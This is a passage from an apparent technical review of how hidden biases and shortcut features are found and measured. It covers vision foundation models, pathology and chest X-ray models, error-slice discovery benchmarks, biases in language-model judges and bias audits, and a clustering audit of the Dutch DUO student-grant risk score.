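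Cropping can explain this. If an angler fills the middle of the frame, most random crops of the photograph will include part of the angler, but many will miss the fish. The network can match the crops using the angler alone, so representing the fish brings little benefit.

CLIP learns features that respond to text and faces because it is trained to match images with captions. Words printed in an image may also appear in its caption, and a face can help match a photograph with a caption that names someone.

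To measure the consequences, the researchers used class labels to train linear classifiers on each model's representations. They tested the classifiers on the original photographs, on truck images with a logo added to each, and on fish photographs that included people, with the classes rebalanced. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
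|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points but had almost no effect on the other models. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text restored its accuracy on these images to 85.0%.

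On photographs with people, SimCLR lost 3.6 points and Barlow Twins lost 7.5, compared with 2.0 for the supervised network. Part of each loss may be because these photographs are harder to classify. The SimCLR and Barlow Twins classifiers still identified the fish correctly at least three-quarters of the time, so the representations did contain information about the fish. But an analyst who clustered the photographs might get groups that separate kinds of people instead of kinds of fish.

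Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such errors come more from the training method than from the data. The fish results support this, because networks with the same architecture lost different amounts of accuracy on the same photographs. The evidence is weaker for CLIP, because it differs from the other models in its training data as well as its method.

### Hospital and scanner signatures

Hospitals prepare and stain tissue slides differently and scan them with different machines, so slides of the same disease can differ in colour and texture. Self-supervised training favours features that recur, so a model can learn these differences, which recur as reliably as biological features.

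de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured which has more influence on similarity. They took 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, found the 50 nearest neighbours of each, and added up two counts over all the patches:

$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

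If 30 of the 50 neighbours shared the cancer type and 40 shared the centre, R would be 30/40, or 0.75. Nine of the ten pathology models scored below 1, and the best, Virchow2, scored 1.2. A model that grouped the patches perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would score roughly 4, because some neighbours would come from the same centre by chance.

A linear probe on one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre a patch came from 99.3% of the time, but the cancer type only 83% of the time. When a nearest-neighbour classifier built on the same model chose the wrong cancer type, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch, compared with 20% expected by chance.

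Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found the same signature in newer models. They tested 20 of them on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images, by using each patch's nearest neighbours to predict which medical centre it came from. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. DINOv2, which learned from ordinary photographs, also scored 0.91, so a model can pick up differences between centres without specialising in pathology.

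All the models encode both the centre and the biology. To find out which affects distance more, Grisi and colleagues compared each patch's distance to similar tissue from other centres with its distance to different tissue from the same centre. The different tissue from the same centre was at least as close for 12.9% of patches with Virchow2 and 99.3% with Hibou-L. Clustering with Hibou-L would therefore probably separate hospitals before it separated tumours from healthy tissue. That is a drawback for someone studying tumours, but it could help someone find out whether a dataset comes from several hospitals.

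#### From representation to diagnosis

A hospital signature is most dangerous when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on slides from two hospitals and varied this correlation, while keeping hospital and diagnosis unrelated in the test slides. They measured the correlation with Cramér's V, which is 0 when diagnosis and hospital are unrelated and 1 when each diagnosis comes from only one hospital. For example, V is 0.5 if 75 of 100 slides from one hospital are malignant and 25 of 100 from the other.

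Accuracy generally fell as V rose, so the classifiers were using the centre as a shortcut. Two models trained on images and captions, CONCH and KEEP, did best on average. With each slide's patches combined in the same way, CONCH averaged 85.0% balanced accuracy across all values of V and all four datasets, while KAIKO, an image-only model, averaged 67.3%. Only six models were compared, so the captions may not explain the difference.

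Correcting the representations afterwards did not reliably help. ComBat, a standard statistical method, shifts and rescales each centre's representations to remove differences between centres. It lowered average accuracy in 34 of 48 comparisons, perhaps because it also removed useful information.

Further training has worked better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that every model it covers became more robust, while neighbouring patches matched in class only slightly less well. The models converged towards about 0.9 on a newer version of the robustness index, which has a maximum of 1.

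Some models also cope well without such training. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, a 2026 study of soft-tissue tumours, tested seven models on slides with different stains and scanners. Three were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. A strong hospital signature therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong diagnosis.

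### What a model encodes and what a classifier uses

Chest X-rays carry similar signatures. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a linear probe identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, for 85.7% of X-rays, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common manufacturer. It identified the institution, out of 37, for 46.6%, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common institution.

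Representations of X-rays also contain demographic information about the patient. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a linear probe predicted sex, age and race better than three experienced radiologists did on 480 chest X-rays.

A classifier built on such a model does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) tested this on 230,697 X-rays. The researchers removed from each representation the part that was linearly related to a patient characteristic, then measured how much a classifier's AUROC fell for ten chest findings. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

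| Characteristic | How well a probe predicts it (AUROC) | Loss in detecting findings after its removal (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of the three to predict and had the least effect on the classifiers. Heart failure was the hardest to predict but had the most effect, probably because it is medically related to what the X-rays show. How closely a characteristic was related to a finding explained about half the variation in these losses.

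The classifiers still performed unequally across racial groups, with an average gap in AUROC of 0.069, 30 to 75 times larger than the effect of removing race. The gaps must therefore have come mostly from something other than a linear use of race, such as differences in image quality or in how the groups' diseases were recorded. The method would also miss a classifier that used race in a more complicated way. A successful probe for race is a reason to check a classifier's errors by group, but it cannot replace that check.

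### Are models fairer without labels?

Human labels can carry prejudice, so training without them might produce fairer models. In *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on three sets of health data recorded over time. They trained more than 100 models, some with supervision from the start and others with a version of SimCLR followed by varying amounts of supervised training.

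The study measured unfairness as the distance of a ratio between groups from 1. If a model missed 12% of cases in one group and 10% in another, the ratio would be 1.2 and the deviation 0.2. Self-supervised training improved fairness by up to 30% and reduced performance by about 2%. The networks had only three main layers, so a large vision model might behave differently. Measuring fairness required group labels, although the self-supervised training did not.

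The results for images are less favourable. Sirotkin and colleagues found more associations in some contrastive models than in a supervised network of the same architecture, and Kauffmann and colleagues found that a supervised network was generally more robust when logos or people were present. Both studies used ResNet-50 networks, so they are weak evidence about current models such as DINOv3, which is far larger and was trained on a different mixture of images. Unlike the study by Yfantidou and colleagues, neither study measured error rates for different groups of people.

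## How often are the discovered patterns right?

A detection method can miss a bias that is present, report one that isn't there, or find a real group of errors but describe it wrongly. The standard benchmarks mostly measure misses, so we can't tell from a high score how many of a method's findings are false or whether people will interpret them correctly.

### Recovering a known bias

To measure misses, researchers need a dataset whose bias they already know. In Waterbirds, the kind of bird is correlated with the background, and in CelebA, blond hair is correlated with gender. A method should find the slices where the correlation fails, such as waterbirds on land and blond men. NICO++ has photographs of several classes in several labelled settings, and researchers select the training images so that each class usually appears in its own setting. They make three versions with different correlation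 strengths, called 75, 90 and 95.

The usual score is Precision@10, the percentage of the top ten images in a method's ranked group that belong to the slice. If the slice is birds in water and seven of the top ten images show birds in water, the score is 70%. Marani and colleagues compared Domino, FACTS and their own variant of FACTS, and Choi and Lim later added ConceptScope to the comparison.

| Precision@10 (%) | Domino | FACTS | FACTS with ViG-Bias | ConceptScope |
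|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CelebA | 87.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NICO++ 75 | 24.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 72.9 |
| NICO++ 90 | 24.0 | 60.8 | 66.7 | 73.1 |
| NICO++ 95 | 24.0 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 74.0 |

Waterbirds is an easy test because it has only two kinds of background. Its test set splits each kind of bird equally between them, so ten waterbirds picked at random would score 50% on average. On NICO++, which has more settings to confuse, about a quarter of the top ten images were wrong even with the best method.

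ConceptScope's lead on NICO++ is partly due to its different approach. It finds the settings in which each class usually appears in the training data, then looks for them in test images of other classes. For example, if boats usually appear on water, it ranks the bird images by how strongly they activate its water concept. Domino and FACTS have to start from a classifier's output, and a classifier can misclassify a bird for reasons unrelated to water.

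All these scores probably overstate how well the methods would do on a new dataset. Precision@10 covers ten images of a slice that may contain hundreds, and it doesn't penalise a method for also returning groups that match no planted bias. Known bias labels also give researchers a score to tune against, which an analyst with unlabelled data would lack. Marani and colleagues adjusted the image-masking threshold separately for each dataset, although their variant beat the original at almost every threshold they tried.

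The planted biases are also strong, and there is usually only one per class. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a more varied benchmark, dcbench, with 886 settings. Its slices come from correlations, rare kinds of images or wrong labels, but the researchers still know every slice in advance.

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) planted biases in models instead of datasets. They built 130 image recognisers by pairing an object detector with a second model that lowers the score when a chosen attribute, such as a beach background, is absent. Their language-model agent, SAIA, proposes an attribute, tests it on generated and edited images, and revises the proposal. Its descriptions predicted a recogniser's behaviour less well when the planted reliance was weaker.

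Li and colleagues also built ten recognisers that each relied on two attributes. SAIA identified both attributes in four cases out of five when the recogniser needed both, but in only one case out of five when either was enough. These samples are very small, but it is plausible that, as the researchers suggest, the agent stops once it has found one attribute that works. An analyst who finds sand in the turtle photographs might likewise stop looking for other patterns.

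### When there is nothing to find

Every dataset in the table contains a bias, so the scores can't show whether a method reports one when there is none. False alarms matter because real biases may be a small minority of the patterns a method considers. Suppose 10 of 200 candidates are real, and a method detects 80% of the real ones and wrongly reports 5% of the others. On average, it will report 8 real biases and 9.5 false ones, so more than half of its findings will be wrong even though both rates look good.

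Small samples make false alarms more likely. One recent procedure looks for a classifier's biases without any labelled images, starting from a written description of the classifier's task. A language model lists attributes that might matter, such as lighting, along with their possible values, such as day and night. It then writes a caption for each combination of class and value, and a search engine or CLIP retrieves matching images. If $A_b$ is the classifier's accuracy on the images for value b, and the attribute has n values, the bias score is

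$$\phi_b=A_b-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq b}A_k$$

If the classifier recognises 90% of minibuses by day and 70% at night, the score for day is 0.2. The procedure needs no task labels or bias labels, although it depends on captions if CLIP retrieves the images.

Its developers retrieved 20 images per caption and set the threshold for a bias at a 5-percentage-point difference in accuracy. With 20 images, each one changes the measured accuracy by 5 points. If the classifier's true accuracy were 80% both by day and at night, the two measured accuracies would still differ by more than 5 points over half the time. Retrieval adds further errors, because fewer than half of the images showed both the intended class and attribute in an automatic check.

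The results on ImageNet photographs with 16 labelled factors are as expected from such noisy measurements. For one classifier, the procedure found 11.2% of the known biases with the right direction and 11.3% with the opposite direction, so it did no better than chance at identifying which images the classifier handled worse. The results on CelebA were better, with 12.3% in the right direction and 6.9% in the opposite direction.

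About 78% of the biases reported on CelebA matched no known bias. Some of these may be false alarms, and others may be real biases that nobody had labelled. Incomplete labels make false alarms hard to count in any open-ended search.

### What people conclude from a cluster

Even a real group of errors is of little use if people misread it. In 2023, Johnson and colleagues tested whether people misread such groups, using 15 computer science students with machine learning experience. The students had difficulties that may well apply to newer methods too, although the network and clustering methods in the study are now old.

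The researchers trained a small network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they produced groups of images with Domino, with PlaneSpot (another method that clusters images using a model's errors) and, as a baseline, by picking errors at random. Participants saw the top 20 images of a group, with the errors marked, and described where the network did worse, for example "broccoli on pizza". Each participant described 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each group.

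This gave 180 descriptions. The researchers found at least 15 other matching images for 136 of them, and counted a description as correct if the network did at least 20 percentage points worse on those images than on the whole class.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions (%) | Standard error (points) | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
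| PlaneSpot | 49 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73 | 6.8 | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. People were right 73% of the time with Domino and about a third of the time without any clustering, so Domino contributed 38 percentage points.

Of the 136 descriptions tested, 70 (51%) were correct. The rate for all 180 could be anywhere from 39% to 63%, depending on how many of the 44 untested descriptions were right. The verdict on each description is also uncertain, because with 15 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 13 points. Some descriptions will therefore have fallen on the wrong side of the 20-point threshold by chance.

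Descriptions of coherent groups were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. For Domino and PlaneSpot groups, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because these methods look for errors, so a group can be coherent and still leave out similar images that the model got right.

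People also disagreed about what they saw. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 groups that Domino and PlaneSpot produced. For 12 groups, each viewer gave a different description.

### Letting a language model name the pattern

Many newer methods use a language model or a model trained on captions to describe the patterns. This saves time and makes the wording more consistent, but the descriptions can still be too vague to use. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) found that Domino's automatic descriptions can be very generic. In one test, Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the objects the tested model missed. A group that large is unlikely to have a single fixable cause.

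*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automatic methods could name known failures. The test used questions with existing topic labels, such as school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require. A topic counted as a known failure pattern if at least a third of a model's answers on it were wrong. For GPT-3.5, five mathematics topics met this threshold and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors.

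The researchers then hid the topic labels and compared four methods. Two methods gave a language model the questions that had been answered incorrectly, and one of these also included questions answered correctly. The other two clustered the questions' representations, then had a language model describe the clusters. Another language model scored how well the descriptions recovered the known topics.

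The results were mixed. The simplest method, which showed GPT-4o only the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, beat an established clustering method in five of seven comparisons and tied in one. A newer clustering method had both the highest score of any method without access to the models' reasoning, 4.53 on mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark, and one of the lowest, 1.67 on health questions. Every topic in the mathematics set was a failure pattern, so a method could do well by listing the topics, but in the health set it had to pick out the two topics that were failure patterns. The scores measure only recall, so naming false patterns doesn't lower them.

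Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object on principle to descriptions generated by caption models. A caption model can describe what a group of images has in common, but it has no access to the classifier's reasoning, so its description may be unrelated to the cause of the errors. The caption model may also add its own biases.

CB-SLICE works on classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" and "asymmetry", and then predict a diagnosis from those concepts alone. It changes each concept prediction in turn and measures how far the diagnosis shifts. It then clusters the errors by the concepts that affect the diagnosis most, so the description of each cluster refers to something the classifier used. However, the method needs both task labels and concept labels, and it can describe errors only in terms of the labelled concepts.

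The objection holds for claims about causes, but a description from an unrelated model can still be true. If a detector misses far more stop signs in snow than elsewhere, that is worth knowing even if a separate caption model supplied the word "snow" and it is still unclear whether snow causes the misses.

The number of named slices may be larger than the number of separate problems. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that improving a model on one slice also improved it on other slices that shared some of the same attributes.

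### Testing the description on fresh data

Checking a description on new images, as Johnson and colleagues did, requires more images when the accuracy gap is small. Suppose a detector's accuracy on a class is known to be 70%. If its accuracy in snow is only 50%, about 45 new images give an 80% chance of confirming the gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. If its accuracy in snow is 65%, nearly 700 are needed.

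Rare groups may have few images. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that statistical analysis may miss a failure that is under-represented in the evaluation data, and the same shortage makes a suspected failure hard to confirm.

Generated images can help get round the shortage. SAIA uses an image generator to make pictures with and without the suspected attribute, then checks whether the recogniser's scores differ. In one example, the agent first concluded that a recogniser identified teddy bears by their "educational settings". It changed its hypothesis when pictures of children playing with the bears scored highest.

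With this method, Li and colleagues found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that a detector trained for driving relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. The image generator could distort such tests, for instance if the teachers it draws outside classrooms also look less like teachers. The agent is also biased towards common associations, and did worse on planted biases that run against them, such as a recogniser that responds to aprons only when men wear them. Real photographs would be a better final check for important findings.

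### Biases in AI judges

Fresh data can also test biases in text. Developers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for the irrelevant features that sway the judge. Its method, BiasScope, is unrelated to ConceptScope and doesn't use clusters or concept dictionaries.

BiasScope starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A second language model, the teacher, rewrites wrong answers to include one of these features. When the judge picks a rewritten answer, it has to explain why, and the teacher searches the explanations for new biases, such as "novelty bias", a preference for new or unusual information. The method requires knowing which answer is correct, but it needs no labels for the biases.

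To validate a proposed bias, the teacher adds it to the wrong answers in a separate test set, JudgeBench. BiasScope keeps the bias if the judge's error rate rises at all:

$$\text{error rate with the bias added}>\text{error rate on the original answers}$$

This directly tests whether the feature affects the judge, but one additional error on JudgeBench's 620 questions is enough to pass. A feature with no real effect would pass almost half the time, so the 14 to 48 validated biases per judge probably include some false ones.

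Across seven judges, the validated biases raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points, from about 42% to 49%. This average is somewhat inflated because Lai and colleagues used the same questions to select the biases and to measure their effect. But selection alone could produce a rise of only about 2 points, so many of the biases are probably real.

It is less clear what the judges were responding to. The rewriting corrected only about 2% of the wrong answers. Length is a bigger concern. On another test set, rewritten answers raised the error rates of two judges by about 21 points, but cutting the answers back to their original length shrank the rise to 2.2 points.

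Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause, because answers rewritten only to be longer, and then cut in the same way, lowered the error rate by 2.5 points. This suggests that the biased content had some effect. But cutting an answer can remove the biased passage or the conclusion, so the experiment can't show how much of the original 21 points came from length. Another useful control would be to have the teacher rewrite the wrong answers without adding bias, since a fluent rewrite may be persuasive in itself.

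The researchers also used ten of the biases to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time. They kept only questions that another model had got wrong, so this figure shows that a judge can be misled, but not how often judges are misled in normal use.

### How reliable are tests that people designed?

Tests for known biases have problems too, so it would be unfair to judge discovered patterns against a perfect standard. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) applied ten tests for gender bias about occupations to ten leading language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Some tests used direct questions, some had the model write a character description or a reference letter, and one made it choose between two equally qualified candidates.

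Eight of the ten tests detected bias. The other two asked about stereotypes so directly that the models nearly always gave a neutral answer.

The tests were much worse at comparing models. To measure reliability, the researchers split each test's questions into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the models similarly. The two most reliable tests scored 0.57 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect consistency, and several scored near or below zero. Adding questions would improve reliability. To reach 0.8, the hiring test would need about 38 questions instead of 12, and a test of agreement with paired statements would need about 1,000 instead of 32.

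The tests also disagreed with one another. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W. If m tests each rank n models, and $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, then

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the sums. W is 1 if all the tests give the same ranking and 0 if every model has the same total. Random rankings from eight tests would average about 0.12, and the real value was 0.07. With only nine models in this comparison, the result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

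One explanation is that leading models are too similar to rank. To test this, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. Several tests became more reliable, but the tests still didn't agree on a ranking, even among the weaker models alone. The researchers take this as evidence that the tests measure different things. They rebuilt all ten tests themselves, so the original versions might behave somewhat differently.

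The direction of the bias depended on the test format. Models tended to favour women when choosing a candidate, but followed male stereotypes when writing freely or identifying whom a pronoun referred to. The contrast was sharper for social class. The models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, although their character descriptions still leaned slightly towards the stereotype. Two reasonable tests of a newly discovered bias could therefore give opposite results, so the test used to confirm it should resemble the task the system will perform.

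## Can unequal treatment be found when nobody recorded who belongs to which group?

A student's file usually doesn't reveal the student's ethnicity, so an auditor can't count how often a system flags students from each group as suspicious. The system may still treat those groups unequally through a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that is correlated with group membership. Clustering the files might reveal the unequal treatment, and a Dutch audit tested this idea on a real government system.

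### The Dutch student grant score

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, checks whether students who claim a grant for living away from their parents really do so. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk score to help choose whom to investigate. The score was a fixed formula, not a trained model. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give it as

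$$\text{risk score}=R_1\times(R_2+R_3)$$

R₁ is 0.8 for university students, 1.0 for students in higher professional education, and 1.1 or 1.2 for students in the two levels of vocational education. R₂ runs from 5 to 120 and is highest for young students who live close to their parents. R₃ adds as many as 30 points for some older students, depending on how young they were when they moved out. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

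For a 20-year-old who lives 8 kilometres from home, R₂ is 65 and R₃ is 0. This student scores 52 (medium risk) at university and 78 (high risk) on the lowest vocational courses. Distance matters even more than education, since no student living more than 20 kilometres away can reach a score of 60.

DUO's staff used the risk category to decide whom to investigate. Their investigations included home visits and conversations with neighbours, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). The Dutch technology site Computable reports that DUO checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

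In June 2023 journalists reported that these checks fell mainly on students with a migration background. According to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, DUO first replied that the algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality. That was true, but the three inputs could still act as proxies for them.

In 2024 the Dutch education minister concluded that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In a letter to parliament, *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*, the minister admitted that the process had no sound basis and apologised for it. The government set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 current and former students. It later added compensation of up to €2,000 per student, at a cost of up to €80 million, according to *Compensation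 for students DUO discriminated against* in the university magazine Cursor.

### Clustering the students

Holstege and colleagues asked whether clustering could have flagged the problem without data on migration background. They knew what it should find because Algorithm Audit, the Dutch organisation where several of them work, had audited the score in 2023 using national statistics.

They used hierarchical bias-aware clustering, which Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya had developed for recommendation systems. It needs a bias metric for each person, which here was 1 for a student with a high-risk rating and 0 for anyone else. The program then works as follows:

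1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters it has not yet tried to split, pick the one where the metric has the highest standard deviation.
3. Split that cluster in two according to the students' characteristics.
4. Keep the split if both halves reach a minimum size and at least one half has an average metric no lower than the original cluster's.
5. Go back to step 2 until there is nothing left to try.

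For the third step the researchers used k-modes, a version of k-means for categorical data. The centre of a cluster is made up of the most common value of each characteristic in that cluster, and a student's distance from the centre is the number of characteristics on which the two differ.

If a share p of a cluster has a high-risk rating, the standard deviation of the metric is √(p(1−p)). This is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.17 when p is 3%, so the program splits clusters with mixed ratings first. The metric only determines which cluster to split. Unlike Domino, which uses a classifier's predictions to form its clusters, k-modes ignores the ratings when it divides the students.

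The condition on the average in step 4 has no effect either, and only the minimum size stops the splitting. A cluster's average always lies between the averages of its two halves, so at least one half equals or exceeds it.

#### Testing the clusters

The researchers fitted the clusters on 80% of the students and assigned each of the other 20% to the cluster with the nearest centre. They then used a chi-squared test to compare the share of high-risk ratings inside each cluster with the share outside it. Because running several tests makes a false positive more likely, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With three clusters, a threshold of 5% becomes about 1.7%.

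They added both precautions to the original method. They simulated 1,000 people in five groups with no true difference in the metric, and confirmed that the clusters need to be tested on fresh data. Without the correction, even the tests on fresh data raised a false alarm far more often than 5% of the time. Five independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about 23% of the time.

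### What the clusters contained

The main analysis covers 214,599 students from 2014. It leaves out 34,050 whose risk category was unknown, for example because DUO did not know how far away their parents lived.

| Cluster | Students | High-risk rating (%) | Non-European migration background, estimated (%) | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3 | 10 | University students living far from their parents |
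| 2 | 123,203 | 19 | 17 | Students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50 | 41 | Vocational students living near their parents |

The result was almost the same for the held-out students. In cluster 3, 49.5% received a high-risk rating, compared with 14.0% outside the cluster.

By 2019 most grants went to vocational students, because the government had stopped offering the grant to new students in higher education. The program then found only two clusters. In one, 46% of students had a high-risk rating and an estimated 36% had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 14% in the other.

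The ratings came from DUO's files, but the figures for migration background did not. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the percentage of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. A student counted if they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe. The researchers then took a weighted average for each cluster:

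$$\text{share in cluster }k=\sum_{c\,\in\,k}\frac{n_c}{n_k}\,p_c$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of students with combination c, $p_c$ is the percentage of them with a non-European background, and $n_k$ is the size of the cluster. For example, if a cluster contained 300 students from a combination where $p_c$ is 50% and 100 from one where it is 10%, the cluster's share would be 40%.

This estimate requires no guesswork about individuals, because students with the same combination always end up in the same cluster. Its errors come mainly from the statistics office's rounding of counts to the nearest ten and its withholding of counts for groups of fewer than ten people.

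### What the Dutch audit shows

The clusters correspond to the group that DUO had disadvantaged, which is encouraging, but the clustering contributed less to this result than the table suggests.

The program clustered the students by education, age and distance, which are the inputs to the score, rather than by a learned representation. The audit therefore provides little evidence about whether such representations can reveal unequal treatment. There are only 160 combinations of the three inputs, and anyone with the formula can work out the score for each. Before the R₃ adjustment, 80 of them reach a score of 60. The audit found that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, which is what the formula was designed to produce.

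For the same reason, the tiny p-values are weak evidence of bias. Clusters formed from a rule's inputs will almost always differ in the rule's output. In another simulation, Holstege and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an outcome unrelated to people's features, and its predictions still differed significantly between clusters. They suggest repeating the test with the true outcomes shuffled and comparing the results, but that requires knowing the outcomes. DUO had investigated only 3,179 of the students, so for most of them nobody knew whether the rating was right.

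The clusters are also a rough stand-in for the group of interest. According to the table, only about 35% of students with a non-European background were in cluster 3, and 59% of the students in cluster 3 did not have such a background. If background made no further difference within each cluster, about 28% of students with a non-European background would have had a high-risk rating, compared with 18% of other students. This 10-point gap is much smaller than the 47-point gap between clusters 3 and 1, but the true gap by background could be larger, because background and rating may also be related within clusters.

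An auditor with the national statistics could estimate the gap more directly by applying the formula to all 160 combinations. That would also separate the effect of each input. For example, students aged 23 and over were more likely to have a non-European background, but the score mostly gave more points to younger students. Age may therefore have narrowed the gap that education and distance created.

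Without the national statistics, an auditor would have seen a cluster of vocational students living near their parents. That cluster might suggest bias by social class as readily as by ethnicity. Finding it would still have been a good reason to ask the statistics office for figures, and someone could have done so in 2014, nine years before the press reports. The method should be more useful for a system whose formula is secret or too complicated to tabulate.

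### Unrecorded groups in a learned representation

A learned representation might reveal more, because it can combine many weak clues. In *SOMnibus*, presented in 2026, Bingham, Arussy and Aran tested whether age and income would reappear in representations of data that omitted them. A longer version, *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026), describes the experiments in detail.

They used a self-organising map, a method from the 1980s that arranges prototype vectors on a square grid. For each person, the program finds the nearest prototype and moves it towards the person's data, along with its neighbours on the grid:

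$$w_j\leftarrow w_j+\alpha\,h(j,j^*)\,(x-w_j)$$

Here x is the person's data, $w_j$ is a prototype and j\* is the nearest one. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and h is 1 for the nearest prototype and smaller for those further away on the grid. With α = 0.75, a person at (3, 4) moves the nearest prototype from (1, 2) to (2.5, 3.5). The method learns a representation without labels, but it isn't self-supervised learning in the usual sense because it has no pretext task.

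Each person's final representation has three numbers. Two give the position of the nearest prototype on the grid, and the third, z, is the distance between the person's data and that prototype. A high z means the person's data fit the map badly.

The researchers trained a separate map for each of five countries on answers to 22 World Values Survey questions about ethics and morals. They then measured how well z ranked people by age, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. The correlation ranged from 0.52 in the United States to 0.85 in Canada. On US census records that left out age, income and capital gains, it was 0.83 for age and 0.69 for income, but only 0.43 for capital gains. Other methods, including PCA, UMAP and autoencoders, reached at most 0.44, even when the researchers chose the best direction in each representation.

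If these correlations are right, they have a direct consequence for fairness. Suppose a representation has an axis that correlates at r with membership of a group that makes up a share p of the population. The average positions of members and non-members on that axis then differ by

$$\frac{|r|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\ \text{standard deviations}$$

With r = 0.8 and two groups of equal size, the difference is 1.6 standard deviations. A program that sorted people along this axis would treat the groups very differently, even without group labels. But a program can use a representation without relying on that axis, as the chest X-ray classifiers made little use of race.

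The correlations themselves may be unreliable. In Canada, no single question correlated with age more strongly than 0.35, and the best linear prediction from PCA's representation of the answers reached only 0.44, so the jump to 0.85 is surprising. The Canadian map also had about 195,000 prototypes for 4,018 people, or nearly 50 per person, so chance differences in training could easily affect how well each person fits.

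A useful check would be to train a flexible model to predict age from the answers and test it on new people. No measure that depends only on someone's answers can track age better than the best possible prediction from those answers. If the flexible model tracked age much less closely than the map did, z would have to reflect something besides the answers, such as the order in which the program processed people.

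Even if the result holds up, the method doesn't identify which attribute it has found. An analyst without the ages would see people arranged along an unlabelled axis, and the researchers needed the ages to identify it. For the census data, they also used the withheld attributes to remove every column that correlated with one of them above 0.3. They correctly point out that this made the task harder for all the methods, but an auditor without the attributes couldn't filter the columns this way. The method is also designed for attributes with a natural order, and they did not test it on race, gender or migration background.

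### Comparing portraits without assigning identities

Image generators depict people who don't exist and so have no gender or ethnicity to record. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) studied the generators' biases without assigning a gender or ethnicity to each person depicted.

To make a reference set, the researchers combined 4 expressions for gender with 17 for ethnicity, including unspecified ones, and put the 68 combinations into prompts for a portrait of a person at work. Three image generators produced 2,040 portraits. A model trained on images and text turned each portrait into a vector, and a clustering algorithm divided the vectors into 24 regions. The researchers described each region by the most common words in the prompts for its portraits. One region, for example, mostly contained portraits from prompts for white men or for people of unspecified gender.

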